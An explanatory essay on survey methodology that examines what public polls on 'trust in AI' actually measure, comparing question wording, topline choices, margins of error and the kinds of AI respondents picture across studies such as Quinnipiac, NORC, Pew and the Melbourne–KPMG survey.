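# What public opinion polls on trust in AI actually measure

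## Background: the polls, the headline figures and what "measuring trust" means

Pollsters ask a sample of people how much they trust artificial intelligence (AI), the information it produces or the companies behind it, then publish the share who chose each answer. Governments, companies and campaigners cite these shares as evidence of what the public thinks. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023.

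According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 21% of American adults think they can trust information from AI most or almost all of the time. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), based on a survey from four months earlier, found that 50% have some or a lot of trust in information from AI. Both organisations found that Americans' use of AI was rising.

### Who runs the polls, and what they want from them

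Quinnipiac University runs regular national polls on politics and public issues. It conducted the AI survey with its schools of computing and business, whose professors supplied comments for the press release. A university gains attention when newspapers quote its poll, so it has a reason to want a clear headline but no obvious reason to prefer a high or low number.

NORC, a non-profit research organisation, says it asks about trust because AI's effect on people's behaviour and decisions is hard to assess without a clear view of that trust. It also runs a polling centre with the Associated Press news agency, and the centre works with outside sponsors. USAFacts, a non-profit that publishes government statistics, paid for the centre's summer 2026 poll on AI and information, and USAFacts staff collaborated on every aspect of the study, according to AP-NORC (2026).

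Consultancies tend to work with an academic partner. The largest example is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG paid for it, and the university team state that they conducted the research independently. They describe public trust as central to the "sustained acceptance and adoption" of AI. A firm whose clients are adopting AI would naturally care about this, but the framing makes low trust look like an obstacle to remove, when it might also be a sound judgement about the technology.

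Campaign groups are more open about wanting a particular result. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which advocates regulation against catastrophic risks from AI, said in *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* that its purpose was to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to use polling to press lawmakers to act. On its current home page, AIPI describes its polling more neutrally, as independent research to inform policymakers, the media and the public.

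Commercial pollsters sell data to companies. Morning Consult interviews people every day about thousands of brands in more than 40 countries, and its clients want to know how their own brands are doing. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) concludes that consumer distrust is a growing threat to the AI industry. Ipsos' *People don’t trust AI tools, but use them anyway* considers whether worries about privacy are holding back people who do not yet use AI. YouGov's headline figure is that 31% of Americans trust AI a lot or somewhat to make recommendations or provide information.

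These interests mostly affect which questions a pollster asks and which percentage ends up in the headline; they don't make the numbers false. Readers can check both the questions and the choice of headline figure wherever the pollster publishes the full questions and answers. People who cite the figures have their own purposes. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists three: developers can fit products to what society expects, civil society groups can advocate more effectively, and policymakers can write rules that reflect public values.

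### Attitude, trust, trustworthiness and reliance

An attitude is a person's evaluation of something. It involves both thoughts and feelings, and it may or may not show in the person's behaviour. Pollsters who study AI ask mainly about what people think. Of the survey questions that Dreksler and colleagues analysed, 88% concerned knowledge, beliefs or judgements, 7% behaviour and 4% emotions.

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first party, whether or not the first party can monitor or control the other. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, which separates trust from cooperation. In the paper's example, an employee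 works smoothly with a colleague he does not trust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. By the same reasoning, an office worker who uses a chatbot because the employer requires it has not shown that they trust it.

Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make a party worth trusting. Mayer and colleagues identify three: ability (skill in the task at hand), benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit) and integrity (keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable). A party can have some of these without the others. A mentor may be brilliant and honest but feel no attachment to a junior colleague, who would then be unwise to confess a mistake to them. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) separates actual from perceived trustworthiness because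 people's impressions can be wrong. The public may see a safe system as untrustworthy or an unsafe one as trustworthy, and polls measure only these perceptions.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on people who work with autopilots, industrial controls and similar machinery, and they insist on separating reliance from trust. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. A person's beliefs about a machine shape their trust in it, trust shapes their intention to use it, and the intention leads to use if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent use. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to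 switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

The two definitions differ slightly, since a "willingness" is closer to an intention than an attitude is. For reading polls, it is close enough to define trust as an attitude of willingness to be vulnerable to a system or an actor because one expects it to perform or behave well. When people tell a pollster that they trust AI, they describe a state of mind. Researchers have to observe separately what people do with an AI system's answer.

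It also matters whether the trust is deserved. Lee and See use the word "calibration" for how well a person's trust matches what the machine can do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, while overreliance means following it when it is wrong. Irlenbusch (2026) points out in *Human Trust in AI* that nobody can tell whether reliance is appropriate from use alone, without evidence of how good the system is. A rise in the share of people who trust AI is therefore neither good nor bad in itself.

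Some philosophers object to speaking of trust in AI at all. They hold that trust is a relation between persons and requires the trusted party to be capable of good will or of responding to obligations, so people can only rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair. The definition by Mayer and colleagues is close to this view, because they wrote it for a party whom the truster perceives as acting with volition. Everett and colleagues reply that people may still treat AI as something they can trust, even if the philosophers are right. They cite an experiment whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". That is probably enough for pollsters, who are asking what respondents feel, since respondents seem to find the question meaningful.

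### Reliability and validity

Trust is what social scientists call a construct, something nobody can observe directly. They measure it through indicators, such as answers to questions, and judge the measure on two properties.

A survey question is reliable if the same person gives the same answer again when nothing has changed. It is valid if the answer reflects the thing named in the question. A question can be reliable without being valid. If people asked "How much do you trust AI?" consistently answered according to how much they like large technology companies, their answers would be reliable but a poor measure of trust in AI. Criterion validity is a narrower test of how well a survey measure predicts the behaviour it is supposed to relate to, which for trust in AI is reliance.

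Academic researchers try to improve both properties by asking several questions about the same construct and combining the answers, so that random errors partly cancel out and the measure covers more aspects of the construct. Even so, they do not agree on what they are measuring. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies that used such scales. Thirteen started from the definition of trust by Mayer and colleagues, thirteen gave no clear definition, and the rest drew on various others. Headline figures like Quinnipiac's and NORC's come from a single question, so they lack the advantages of combining several answers. Dreksler and colleagues add that researchers have done little to test the validity and reliability of the constructs in general surveys about AI. The polls may still be valid, but readers cannot take that for granted,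 as they might with a long-established psychological scale.

### How to read a topline and a margin of error

A topline is the single percentage for the whole sample that a pollster puts in the release. It often combines neighbouring answers and leaves out the others, so the same survey can support different headlines. Dreksler and colleagues cite a survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics in which 28% of British adults said that AI has more risks than benefits, 14% said the reverse, and 43% said that risks and benefits were equal. A headline could accurately report that 28% of adults see more risks than benefits, that pessimists outnumber optimists by two to one, or that the largest group sees risks and benefits as equal.

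The margin of error describes how far a result may stray from the true population figure because the pollster interviewed a sample and not everyone. By convention it covers 95% of cases: if the pollster drew many random samples of the same kind, about 95 in 100 would give a result within the margin. For a simple random sample the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave the answer and n is the number of respondents. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 adults. With p at 0.5, where the margin is widest, the formula gives 2.6 percentage points. Quinnipiac published 3.3 points, because it included the design effect, an allowance for the precision that a pollster loses through a more complicated sampling method and through weighting (counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample resembles the population). A margin of 3.3 points is what a simple random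 sample of about 880 people would give. Putting n = 880 and p = 0.21 into the formula yields 2.7 points, so the 21% stands for something between roughly 18% and 24%.

Chance cannot explain the 29-point gap between Quinnipiac and NORC. NORC surveyed 1,090 people from its own panel. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of similar size on the same panel, had a published margin of error of 4.1 points, so it is reasonable to assume about the same here. The margin on the difference between two separate polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, which in this case is √(2.7² + 4.1²), or about 5 points.

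But a small margin of error doesn't guarantee a good measure. The margin covers only the chance involved in drawing the sample, not misunderstood questions, leading answer options or any difference between the people who respond and the people who hang up. It is also larger for subgroups. Quinnipiac gives a margin of 4.3 points for the 800 employed adults in its sample.

### What could lie behind a trust figure

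There are four main candidates, and more than one can be at work in the same poll.

Respondents may hold a settled attitude and report it. In that case, the same people should give the same answer some weeks later, and their answers should fit their other views and, to some degree, their conduct. Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that 22% of respondents chose one of the two most trusting answers, and 21% did so when Quinnipiac asked the identical question in 2026. This is consistent with settled attitudes, but Quinnipiac interviewed a new sample each time. Totals can stay the same while individuals change their minds in both directions, or while many of them give non-attitudes, which are answers made up on the spot by people with no settled view. Only repeated interviews with the same people can rule this out.

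A headline figure may depend heavily on the wording of the question and the answers offered. Pollsters can test this with a split-ballot experiment, in which they give random halves of one sample different versions of a question. The halves differ only by chance, so if their answers differ by clearly more than the margin of error, the wording is responsible. Comparing finished polls from two organisations is a much weaker test, because their dates, samples and interviewing methods also differ.

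Respondents may also be thinking of different things. One pictures a chatbot, another facial recognition, a third a self-driving car, and the headline figure averages their answers as if the question were the same. Mayer and colleagues regard trust as specific to a domain, in the way that people trust a colleague with the accounts but not with an important customer, so trust in one kind of AI may not extend to another. Pollsters can check by asking respondents what came to mind, or by naming particular systems and seeing whether reported trust changes.

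Finally, an answer about AI may express a general mood about technology, companies and government. The workplace model of Mayer and colleagues includes a propensity to trust, a stable trait that differs between people and matters most when they know nothing about the other party. Many respondents know little about AI, so their answers may reflect this trait more than any view of AI. To test this, a pollster has to ask about other institutions in the same survey and see how much of the distrust is specific to AI.

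Morning Consult's data are mixed on whether distrust of AI comes from a general suspicion of institutions. Laughlin subtracts the share of Americans who say that an institution cannot be trusted to use AI responsibly from the share who say that it can. AI companies score −14, large technology companies −18, news organisations −22 and the federal government −28, which looks like a broad suspicion of institutions with AI companies somewhere in the middle. Yet AI has the tenth-highest level of distrust among the 198 brand categories that the firm compares, so general suspicion of business is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Such suspicion may also be reasonable. Benevolence and integrity are part of trustworthiness, and a person who doubts that AI companies have them has a reason to withhold trust, however accurate the software is. In that case, a low figure reflects the standing of the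 companies and of the governments that oversee them much more than how people rate a chatbot's answers.

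## Which kind of trust the question asks about

Pollsters use the phrase "trust in AI" for answers to several different questions. They ask people whether they would rely on an AI system, whether they think AI is accurate and safe, whether they approve of its use, or whether they trust the executives who sell it. The results can differ by more than 20 percentage points among the same people, so anyone citing a trust figure should first find out which question produced it.

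### One survey, three levels of "trust"

The 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues is the best place to see this, because the same 48,340 people answered several kinds of question between November 2024 and January 2025. The University of Melbourne and KPMG funded the survey. The university team ran it with advice from a board of academics and industry experts, and published enough of the questions and cut-offs for readers to see how it calculated the headline figures.

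The researchers measured trust with seven items that begin "How willing are you to". Respondents rate, for example, their willingness to rely on information or content from an AI system, to share personal information so that the system can perform a task, and simply to trust AI systems. The answers run from completely unwilling to completely willing, with "neither willing nor unwilling" in the middle. These items follow the definition of trust as willingness to be vulnerable.

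The survey measured perceived trustworthiness by asking respondents how much they agreed with nine statements about most AI applications, such as that these applications "produce output that is accurate" or "are safe and secure to use". It measured acceptance by asking how much respondents accept or approve of the use of AI: not at all, slightly, moderately, highly or completely.

| Measure | Answers counted in the headline figure | Share | Answers left out |
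|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Somewhat willing or more | 46% | Neither willing nor unwilling (19%), unwilling (35%) |
| Perceived trustworthiness | Somewhat agree or more | 58% | Neutral or disagree (42%) |
| Acceptance | Moderately, highly or completely | 72% | Not at all or slightly (28%) |

The researchers instead chose as their topline for trust that 54% of people are "wary about trusting AI". They added the 35% who were unwilling to trust AI to the 19% who chose the neutral midpoint. The same answers would support the headline that more people are willing to trust AI than unwilling, by 46% to 35%. It is hard to know how many of the 19% are wary. Someone who picks the midpoint may have mixed feelings, as the researchers imply by calling this group "ambivalent", but may also have no view or think that it depends on the system.

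For acceptance, the researchers counted the middle option as favourable. The 72% who accept AI are made up of 39% who chose "moderately" and 33% who accept it highly or completely. The two scales arguably call for different treatment, since "moderately" expresses some acceptance while "neither willing nor unwilling" expresses no willingness. Still, the contrast between 54% wary and 72% accepting depends heavily on how the researchers grouped the answers. If they had counted only the answers above the middle option on both scales, they would have reported 46% trust and 33% acceptance, and the public would have seemed readier to trust AI than to accept it.

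The gap between trust (46%) and perceived trustworthiness (58%) is more reliable, because both figures leave out the midpoint. It also appears in both advanced economies (39% against 52%) and emerging ones (57% against 69%). Gillespie and colleagues attribute the gap to risk. People can judge a system trustworthy without risk, but relying on its output or giving it personal data exposes them to a loss. The two measures are still closely related, with a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. Part of the gap may come from the format. The trustworthiness items that the researchers quote are favourable statements, and some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence.

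The 58% combines two different judgements. On technical ability (accurate and reliable output and a helpful service), 65% rated AI as trustworthy. On safe and ethical use (security, privacy, fairness and avoiding harm), 52% did. In Finland, half of respondents thought AI provides a helpful service, a third thought it safe and secure, and a quarter were willing to trust it. A software company could quote the 65% and a campaign group the 52%, and both would be reporting how trustworthy the same people think AI is.

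Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar division in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*. They developed a trust scale for chatbots and similar systems with respondents in China and the United States. They used factor analysis, a statistical method which groups together items people tend to answer alike, on a sample of 1,546 people and then checked the result on another 1,426. The items formed four groups, rather than the single group that should have appeared if trust in AI were one thing. The groups were competence; benevolence and integrity; emotional trust; and perceived risk.

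A pollster who asks only "Do you trust AI?" leaves respondents to decide which kind of trust is meant. YouGov (2026) reported in February that 35% of Americans trust AI at least a fair amount and 58% don't trust it much or at all. The pollster can't tell from these answers whether the 58% doubt AI's accuracy, its safety or something else.

Willingness to trust AI also depends on what people would be trusting it with. For AI in healthcare, Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% were willing to share information with the system, but only 48% were willing to rely on its output. They suggest that people regard sharing information as a routine part of medical care. In YouGov's December 2025 survey, 41% of Americans expressed distrust of AI, but 68% would not let it act without their specific approval. So at least 27% of respondents would not let AI act without their approval but did not say they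 distrust it. That may be ordinary caution, since people who trust their accountant may still want to see their tax return before it is filed.

### Trust in the output and trust in the people behind it

The discussion so far has been about trust in the software. Pollsters also ask about trust in the people who build it and the organisations that use it, and journalists often report all three as trust in AI.

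In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked people how much of the time they think they can trust "the information generated by ...". The question is about output, so the 21% who answered "most of the time" or "almost all of the time" were judging how often the information is right. But the summary at the top of the poll's release reads "Trust in AI remains low", and Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* reported that 76% believe they can trust AI only some of the time or hardly ever. Both leave out the word "information", so a reader could easily take the result as a measure of trust in the AI industry.

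In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll asked American adults how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies. 3% had a lot of trust, 21% had some, 29% had not so much and 45% had none at all, which makes 24% with at least some trust and 74% with little or none. Comparing that 24% with the 21% who trust AI's information is not very informative, because Quinnipiac surveyed different people six months apart and asked how much they trusted the leaders but how often they trusted the information. To find out whether Americans trust the software more than its makers, a pollster would need to ask the same people both questions with the same answer options.

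In November 2026, YouGov asked people to rate the trustworthiness of the same leaders of major AI companies (*How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders*, 2026), whereas Quinnipiac had asked about trust. The words "in general" also invite a judgement of character, which might include how the leaders treat their staff or whom they support in politics. If people judge executives as they judge software, YouGov's wording should produce somewhat more favourable answers, because respondents can rate a person as trustworthy without imagining themselves relying on that person. A difference between the two polls would therefore not show that opinion changed between September and November.

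Many Americans may also not know who these leaders are. In a Morning Consult poll published by Tech Oversight (2026), a campaign group, 44% had no opinion of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, while only 18% had no opinion of Mark Zuckerberg, who was famous long before Meta built chatbots. Yet 98% of Quinnipiac's respondents said how much they trust AI leaders. This suggests that many people were judging a type of person, perhaps the technology billionaire, and not how particular executives have handled AI. Such answers can still be sincere, since a person can distrust bankers as a class without being able to name one.

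Naming the executives solves this problem, but it also lets people's other opinions of them affect the answers. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a survey for the broadcaster CNBC in which more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 said whether they trusted nine executives to act responsibly on AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, with 35% trusting him. Alex Karp of the data analysis company Palantir did worst, with 81% not trusting him, and 71% did not trust Zuckerberg. The question was limited to AI, but respondents could hardly set aside what they already thought of Zuckerberg because of Facebook.

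Pollsters may also ask about the organisations that use AI, most of which don't develop it. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% of Americans trust businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly. This question covers an employer that screens job applicants with software it bought, while Quinnipiac's question about AI company leaders does not. The distinction matters to anyone acting on these figures, because making a chatbot's answers more accurate might raise trust in its output but gives people no particular reason to think better of the company's motives or of an employer's hiring practices.

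### Why concern is not distrust

Questions about emotions cause a different confusion. Quinnipiac's March release reported that 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. Journalists readily turn such findings into stories about trust. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) has a headline about trust, but its summary compares two feelings, describing the public as "more wary than wowed".

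Concern is about what might happen, so people can feel it about something they trust. A translator who uses AI every day and finds it excellent may be very worried about AI for that reason. *Beyond the machine* (2026) reports a survey of 3,235 people in Japan and the United Kingdom. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara had expected people who thought AI would replace their job to trust it less, but in Japan these people trusted it more, and in the UK there was no relationship. Conversely, someone who never uses AI and thinks its answers are worthless may have no strong feelings about it.

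People can also be both concerned and excited about AI. Quinnipiac's two figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of respondents were both. Gillespie and colleagues asked how strongly people felt various emotions about AI. They found that 68% were at least moderately optimistic and 61% were at least moderately worried, so at least 29% felt both.

Questions about emotions are still relevant to trust. Pickering and colleagues also found that optimism about AI's benefits went with higher trust in both countries, and that fear went with lower trust, more strongly in the UK. A rise in concern may therefore be a reason to expect trust to fall, but a pollster would have to ask about trust to know whether it had.

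Preferences are easy to misread in the same way. According to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted both AI and a human doctor to evaluate medical scans, even if AI had proved more accurate. Another 14% wanted only a human and 3% only AI. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that this desire for a second opinion "reflects the lack of trust in AI". It might, but people also seek second opinions when they trust their doctor, and they may want someone who can explain the diagnosis or answer for a mistake. The same results could equally be reported as 84% wanting AI to evaluate scans, either alone or with a doctor.

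### Support for AI without trust in it

Policymakers often care less about whether the public trusts AI than about whether it will support AI, and early research suggested that trust may be a poor guide to support. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe reported in 2019 that Americans who trusted the organisations developing AI were no more likely than others to support its development.

That result is now historical, because Zhang and Dafoe collected their data in 2018, when much of the public thought of AI as a technology of the future. Zhang (2021), in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, still listed how institutions' reputations affect trust in AI as a subject for future research. Zhang also suggested that survey questions about AI's effects on society, or about support for developing it, might actually measure general trust in AI. If so, questions about support and questions about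 trust should produce similar results.

An experiment the following year found that they did not. *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"* (Kreps, George and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 1,008 Americans in October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Respondents read descriptions of imaginary AI systems in a conjoint design, which varies several features at random to measure how much each one affects people's answers. The systems differed in their field (cars, armed drones, surgery, moderation of social media or police surveillance), how far they acted without human control, their precision (85%, 90% or 99%) and who regulated them, giving 135 possible combinations. After each description, respondents rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that they supported the use of AI in that setting, and then that they trusted it.

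Support was higher than trust, and the difference was especially clear for police surveillance, which also had more support than the other fields. Kreps and colleagues call this the "trust paradox". In a second experiment, they found four beliefs that seemed to help explain why people support AI they do not trust: fear of missing out on something others are using, hope that later versions will deserve more trust, judgement that the benefits outweigh the risks, and expectation of greater efficiency.

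The design has an advantage over comparing toplines because the same people gave both answers, about the same system and on the same scale. The gap therefore can't come from different cut-offs, as the gap between trust and acceptance in the Melbourne survey partly does. But the gap isn't enough to establish a "paradox". Average support would exceed average trust if many people strongly agreed that they supported a system and merely agreed that they trusted it, which would not be puzzling. Kreps and colleagues also describe the paradox as a willingness to "support or use" untrusted technology, though their first experiment measured only support. Supporting police surveillance is very different from using it, since a citizen who supports it does not operate the system and may expect the police to use it mostly on other people.

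Later studies have found closer links between trust, support and institutions than the 2019 result suggests. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, trust and acceptance correlated at 0.70. This is compatible with the trust paradox, because a population can support AI more than it trusts it even if the people who trust it most also support it most. After allowing for the other factors in the researchers' statistical model, acceptance was 0.43 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread) higher for each increase of one standard deviation in trust. The strongest predictor of trust was a combination of confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI and a belief that current laws and safeguards are adequate.

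Pickering and colleagues likewise found that people in both Japan and the UK who trusted their government, university scientists and other people in general had more trust in AI. This is compatible with the 2019 finding, because Pickering and colleagues were predicting trust in AI, while Zhang and Dafoe were predicting support for its development. Neither of the later surveys can establish causation, and a general tendency to trust may explain all of these answers. A low trust figure in a poll is therefore some evidence of weak support, but a poor estimate of how much support there is.

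### How to classify a trust question

The following steps work for most published polls, provided that the pollster has released the full wording.

1. Find the question and all its answer options, and set the headline aside.
2. Look at what respondents had to say about themselves or about AI. "Willing to rely on", "share with" or "let it act" indicates trust. "Accurate", "safe" or "trustworthy" indicates perceived trustworthiness. "Accept", "support" or "oppose" indicates support, "concerned" or "excited" an emotion, and "prefer" a preference. "Have you used" concerns behaviour.
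3. Identify the party to be trusted: the information, the system, the company that made it, its leaders, or the organisation that uses it.
4. Note the task. If the pollster named none, respondents will have supplied their own.
5. Check which answers the pollster added together for the topline, and where the middle option went.

Some questions fall into several categories at once. YouGov's *How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot* (2026) is about a chatbot run by the federal government for a fairly harmless task, answering questions about government services. Respondents might report low trust because they doubt chatbots, dislike the current administration or had a bad experience with a government office. The pollster could begin to separate these reasons with a split-ballot experiment, asking half the sample the same question about a chatbot run by a private company.

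## Which "AI" respondents have in mind

Many trust questions refer only to "AI" rather than to a specific use, such as a government chatbot, so respondents have to decide for themselves what the term covers. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that 99 (39%) were about AI in general. It also found that attitudes depend heavily on how AI is used. People tend to support AI that assists a professional, as in medical diagnosis, and to be more sceptical when it threatens civil liberties, as in surveillance.

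The object of a question is the thing that a respondent pictures when answering it. If respondents picture different objects, the topline is a weighted average:

topline = (w₁ × t₁) + (w₂ × t₂) + …

where each w is the share of the sample picturing a particular object and each t is the share of those people who trust it. Suppose that half of a sample pictures a chatbot, which 60% of them trust, and half pictures facial recognition, which 30% of them trust. The pollster will report 45%, which is wrong for both groups. Now suppose that news about police cameras leads more people to think of facial recognition, so that 70% picture it and 30% picture a chatbot. The topline falls to 39%, although trust in each technology is the same as before.

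### What comes to mind first

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults for the first type of AI that came to mind (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, followed by robots or science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI or large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT (6%). Another 4% named the internet or technology in general, 3% named search engines, and 4% gave a negative opinion of AI instead of naming a technology. These categories add up to 61%, so nearly four in ten gave a rarer answer or none.

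In an earlier YouGov poll, Americans chose from a list of ten technologies. Robotic automation came first with 20%, followed by text-generation tools with 13% and customer support chatbots with 10%. The two polls are hard to compare because a list suggests answers that people might not have thought of. YouGov also found that people aged 45 and over were most likely to think of robotics, while younger adults were more likely to think of text generators. If older people report less trust in AI, part of the difference may be that they have a different technology in mind.

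### The Second Raven study

Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* examines how much these differences matter. The firm, which uses AI to interview survey respondents, wanted to explain why two polls from 2025 seemed to disagree. Ipsos had found that 42% of Americans said AI's benefits outweigh its costs and 41% said the reverse. Pew had found that 50% were concerned about AI and only 10% were excited.

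On 30 October 2025, Second Raven asked 500 US adults, matched to the census, whether they agreed with the Ipsos statement that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had pictured. Most had thought of generative tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Others had thought of virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some had pictured something abstract or futuristic.

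The firm found that a more important difference was which effects of AI people had considered. Most had thought only about effects on individuals, such as whether AI helps them find information or saves them time. The other 36% had considered at least some effects on society. They mentioned job losses most often, followed closely by privacy and surveillance, and some worried about misinformation or large companies taking most of the gains.

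| Effects considered | Share of sample | More benefits than drawbacks | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 64% | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 36% | 31% | 39% |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 20% |

Second Raven concludes that what respondents were thinking about "determined entirely" how they answered. The study can't establish this, because it didn't assign respondents to think about individuals or society. Their existing attitudes may have shaped what they thought about. Someone who already dislikes AI may look for reasons and think of job losses, while someone who enjoys using a chatbot may think no further. The interviews also took place after people had answered, so some may have been justifying their answer instead of recalling what they had pictured. Finally, the firm was presenting its own interviewing method, so it has an interest in finding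 that ordinary polls miss something.

The group that had considered society was also small, at only about 180 people, so the margin of error on the gap between two of its answers is about 12 points. The 8-point gap between 31% and 39% is therefore too small to show that this group leaned against AI. The 31-point difference between 62% and 31% agreement is well outside its margin of error of about 9 points.

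Second Raven also did not reproduce the result it set out to explain. It describes its topline as familiar, but only 20% of its respondents disagreed with the statement, compared with the 41% it reports for Ipsos. Ipsos had asked about benefits, while Pew had asked about emotions.

A split-ballot experiment could test whether the frame changes the answer by asking a random half of the sample about AI's effects on them and the other half about its effects on society. Pollsters can also separate the two judgements without an interview by asking everyone both questions. The questionnaire in Pew Research Center's *Wave 187* (2026) has one question about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years and another about its impact on "you, personally".

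### Products that people do not count as AI

Respondents may also overlook AI that they use every day. In the 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 90% of respondents used social media, but 47% did not know that it relies on AI. In the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, that share barely changed, from 44% to 46%, even though ChatGPT had made AI famous in the meantime. A respondent who says they distrust AI may therefore rely on it for much of what they read, and people who are angry about what social media shows them may not blame AI.

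The term a poll uses also affects which applications people have in mind. Appendix C of Zhang and Dafoe's 2019 report describes an experiment in which 2,000 Americans each saw one of four terms at random (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and picked which of ten applications used that technology. The term made a clear difference for all of them except social robots, including Google Search, film recommendations and driverless cars. On average, people who saw "automation" picked about one more application than those who saw "AI", and those who saw "robotics" picked about half an application fewer. Carelessness explains some of the odder answers, since people who failed to tick "robots" under "robotics" also tended to have unusual completion times. People have surely changed their minds about some of these products since 2018, but pollsters still can't assume that related terms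 are interchangeable.

The examples pollsters give can affect answers as much as the term they use. When YouGov gave generative AI and voice assistants as examples, 81% of Americans said they had used AI at some point. In Pew's February survey, 51% said they did not use AI chatbots. Someone who only asks a smart speaker for the weather would count as an AI user in YouGov's poll but not as a chatbot user in Pew's.

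### Trust by application and by name

Gillespie and colleagues tried to deal with this problem by giving everyone a definition of AI, then randomly assigning each person to answer about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in human resources, or AI in general. Respondents read a description of their assigned subject before saying how willing they were to trust it. The survey's headline figure of 46% willing to trust AI is therefore an average across four questions.

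| Object | Willing to trust | Neither | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in healthcare | 52% | 18% | 30% |
| AI in general | 45% | 19% | 36% |
| Generative AI | 44% | 19% | 37% |
| AI in human resources | 42% | 19% | 39% |

The researchers assigned the objects at random to a very large sample, so chance can't explain the 10-point gap between healthcare and human resources. Healthcare AI was the most trusted application in 42 of the 47 countries. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people see a direct benefit in better diagnosis and generally trust doctors. The descriptions may also have contributed to the gap. Respondents read that healthcare AI is "used to improve the diagnosis of disease", whereas human resources AI helps managers predict "who is most likely to quit", a use few employees would welcome.

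Two names for closely related technology can get different trust ratings. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which 1,099 US adults answered in 2023. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they trusted each of four technologies. The average was 3.75 for chatbots, 3.99 for large language models, 3.74 for robots and 4.15 for game-playing AI.

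The gap between chatbots and large language models is small, at about an eighth of a standard deviation, but too large to explain by chance. Chatbots may have scored lower because the word reminds people of frustrating customer service. Alternatively, many people in 2023 may not have known what a large language model was and chosen the middle of the scale, which would fit an average so close to 4. In that case, the higher score for large language models would reflect unfamiliarity more than trust.

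### The images behind the answers

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) studied how people picture AI by asking them for metaphors. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the researchers recruited nearly 13,000 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and asked them to complete a sentence beginning "AI is like". They sorted the 11,790 usable answers using software and their own judgement, and found 20 common images. The most frequent were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%), while only 57 people compared AI to a thief.

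The respondents also answered three questions about trust. In the researchers' statistical model, demographics, the date and how often people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. The 20 metaphors explained another 3%, and scores for how human-like, warm and competent each metaphor made AI sound explained a further 6%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain trusted it more than others did, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it much less.

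How people picture AI is therefore related to how much they trust it, but most of the variation in trust has other sources. The relationship is also partly circular, because someone who describes AI as a wise old friend has already expressed trust. We should therefore expect the software's warmth score for that description to predict their answer about trust. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot establish causation, and that thinking of a metaphor first may have influenced the answers about trust.

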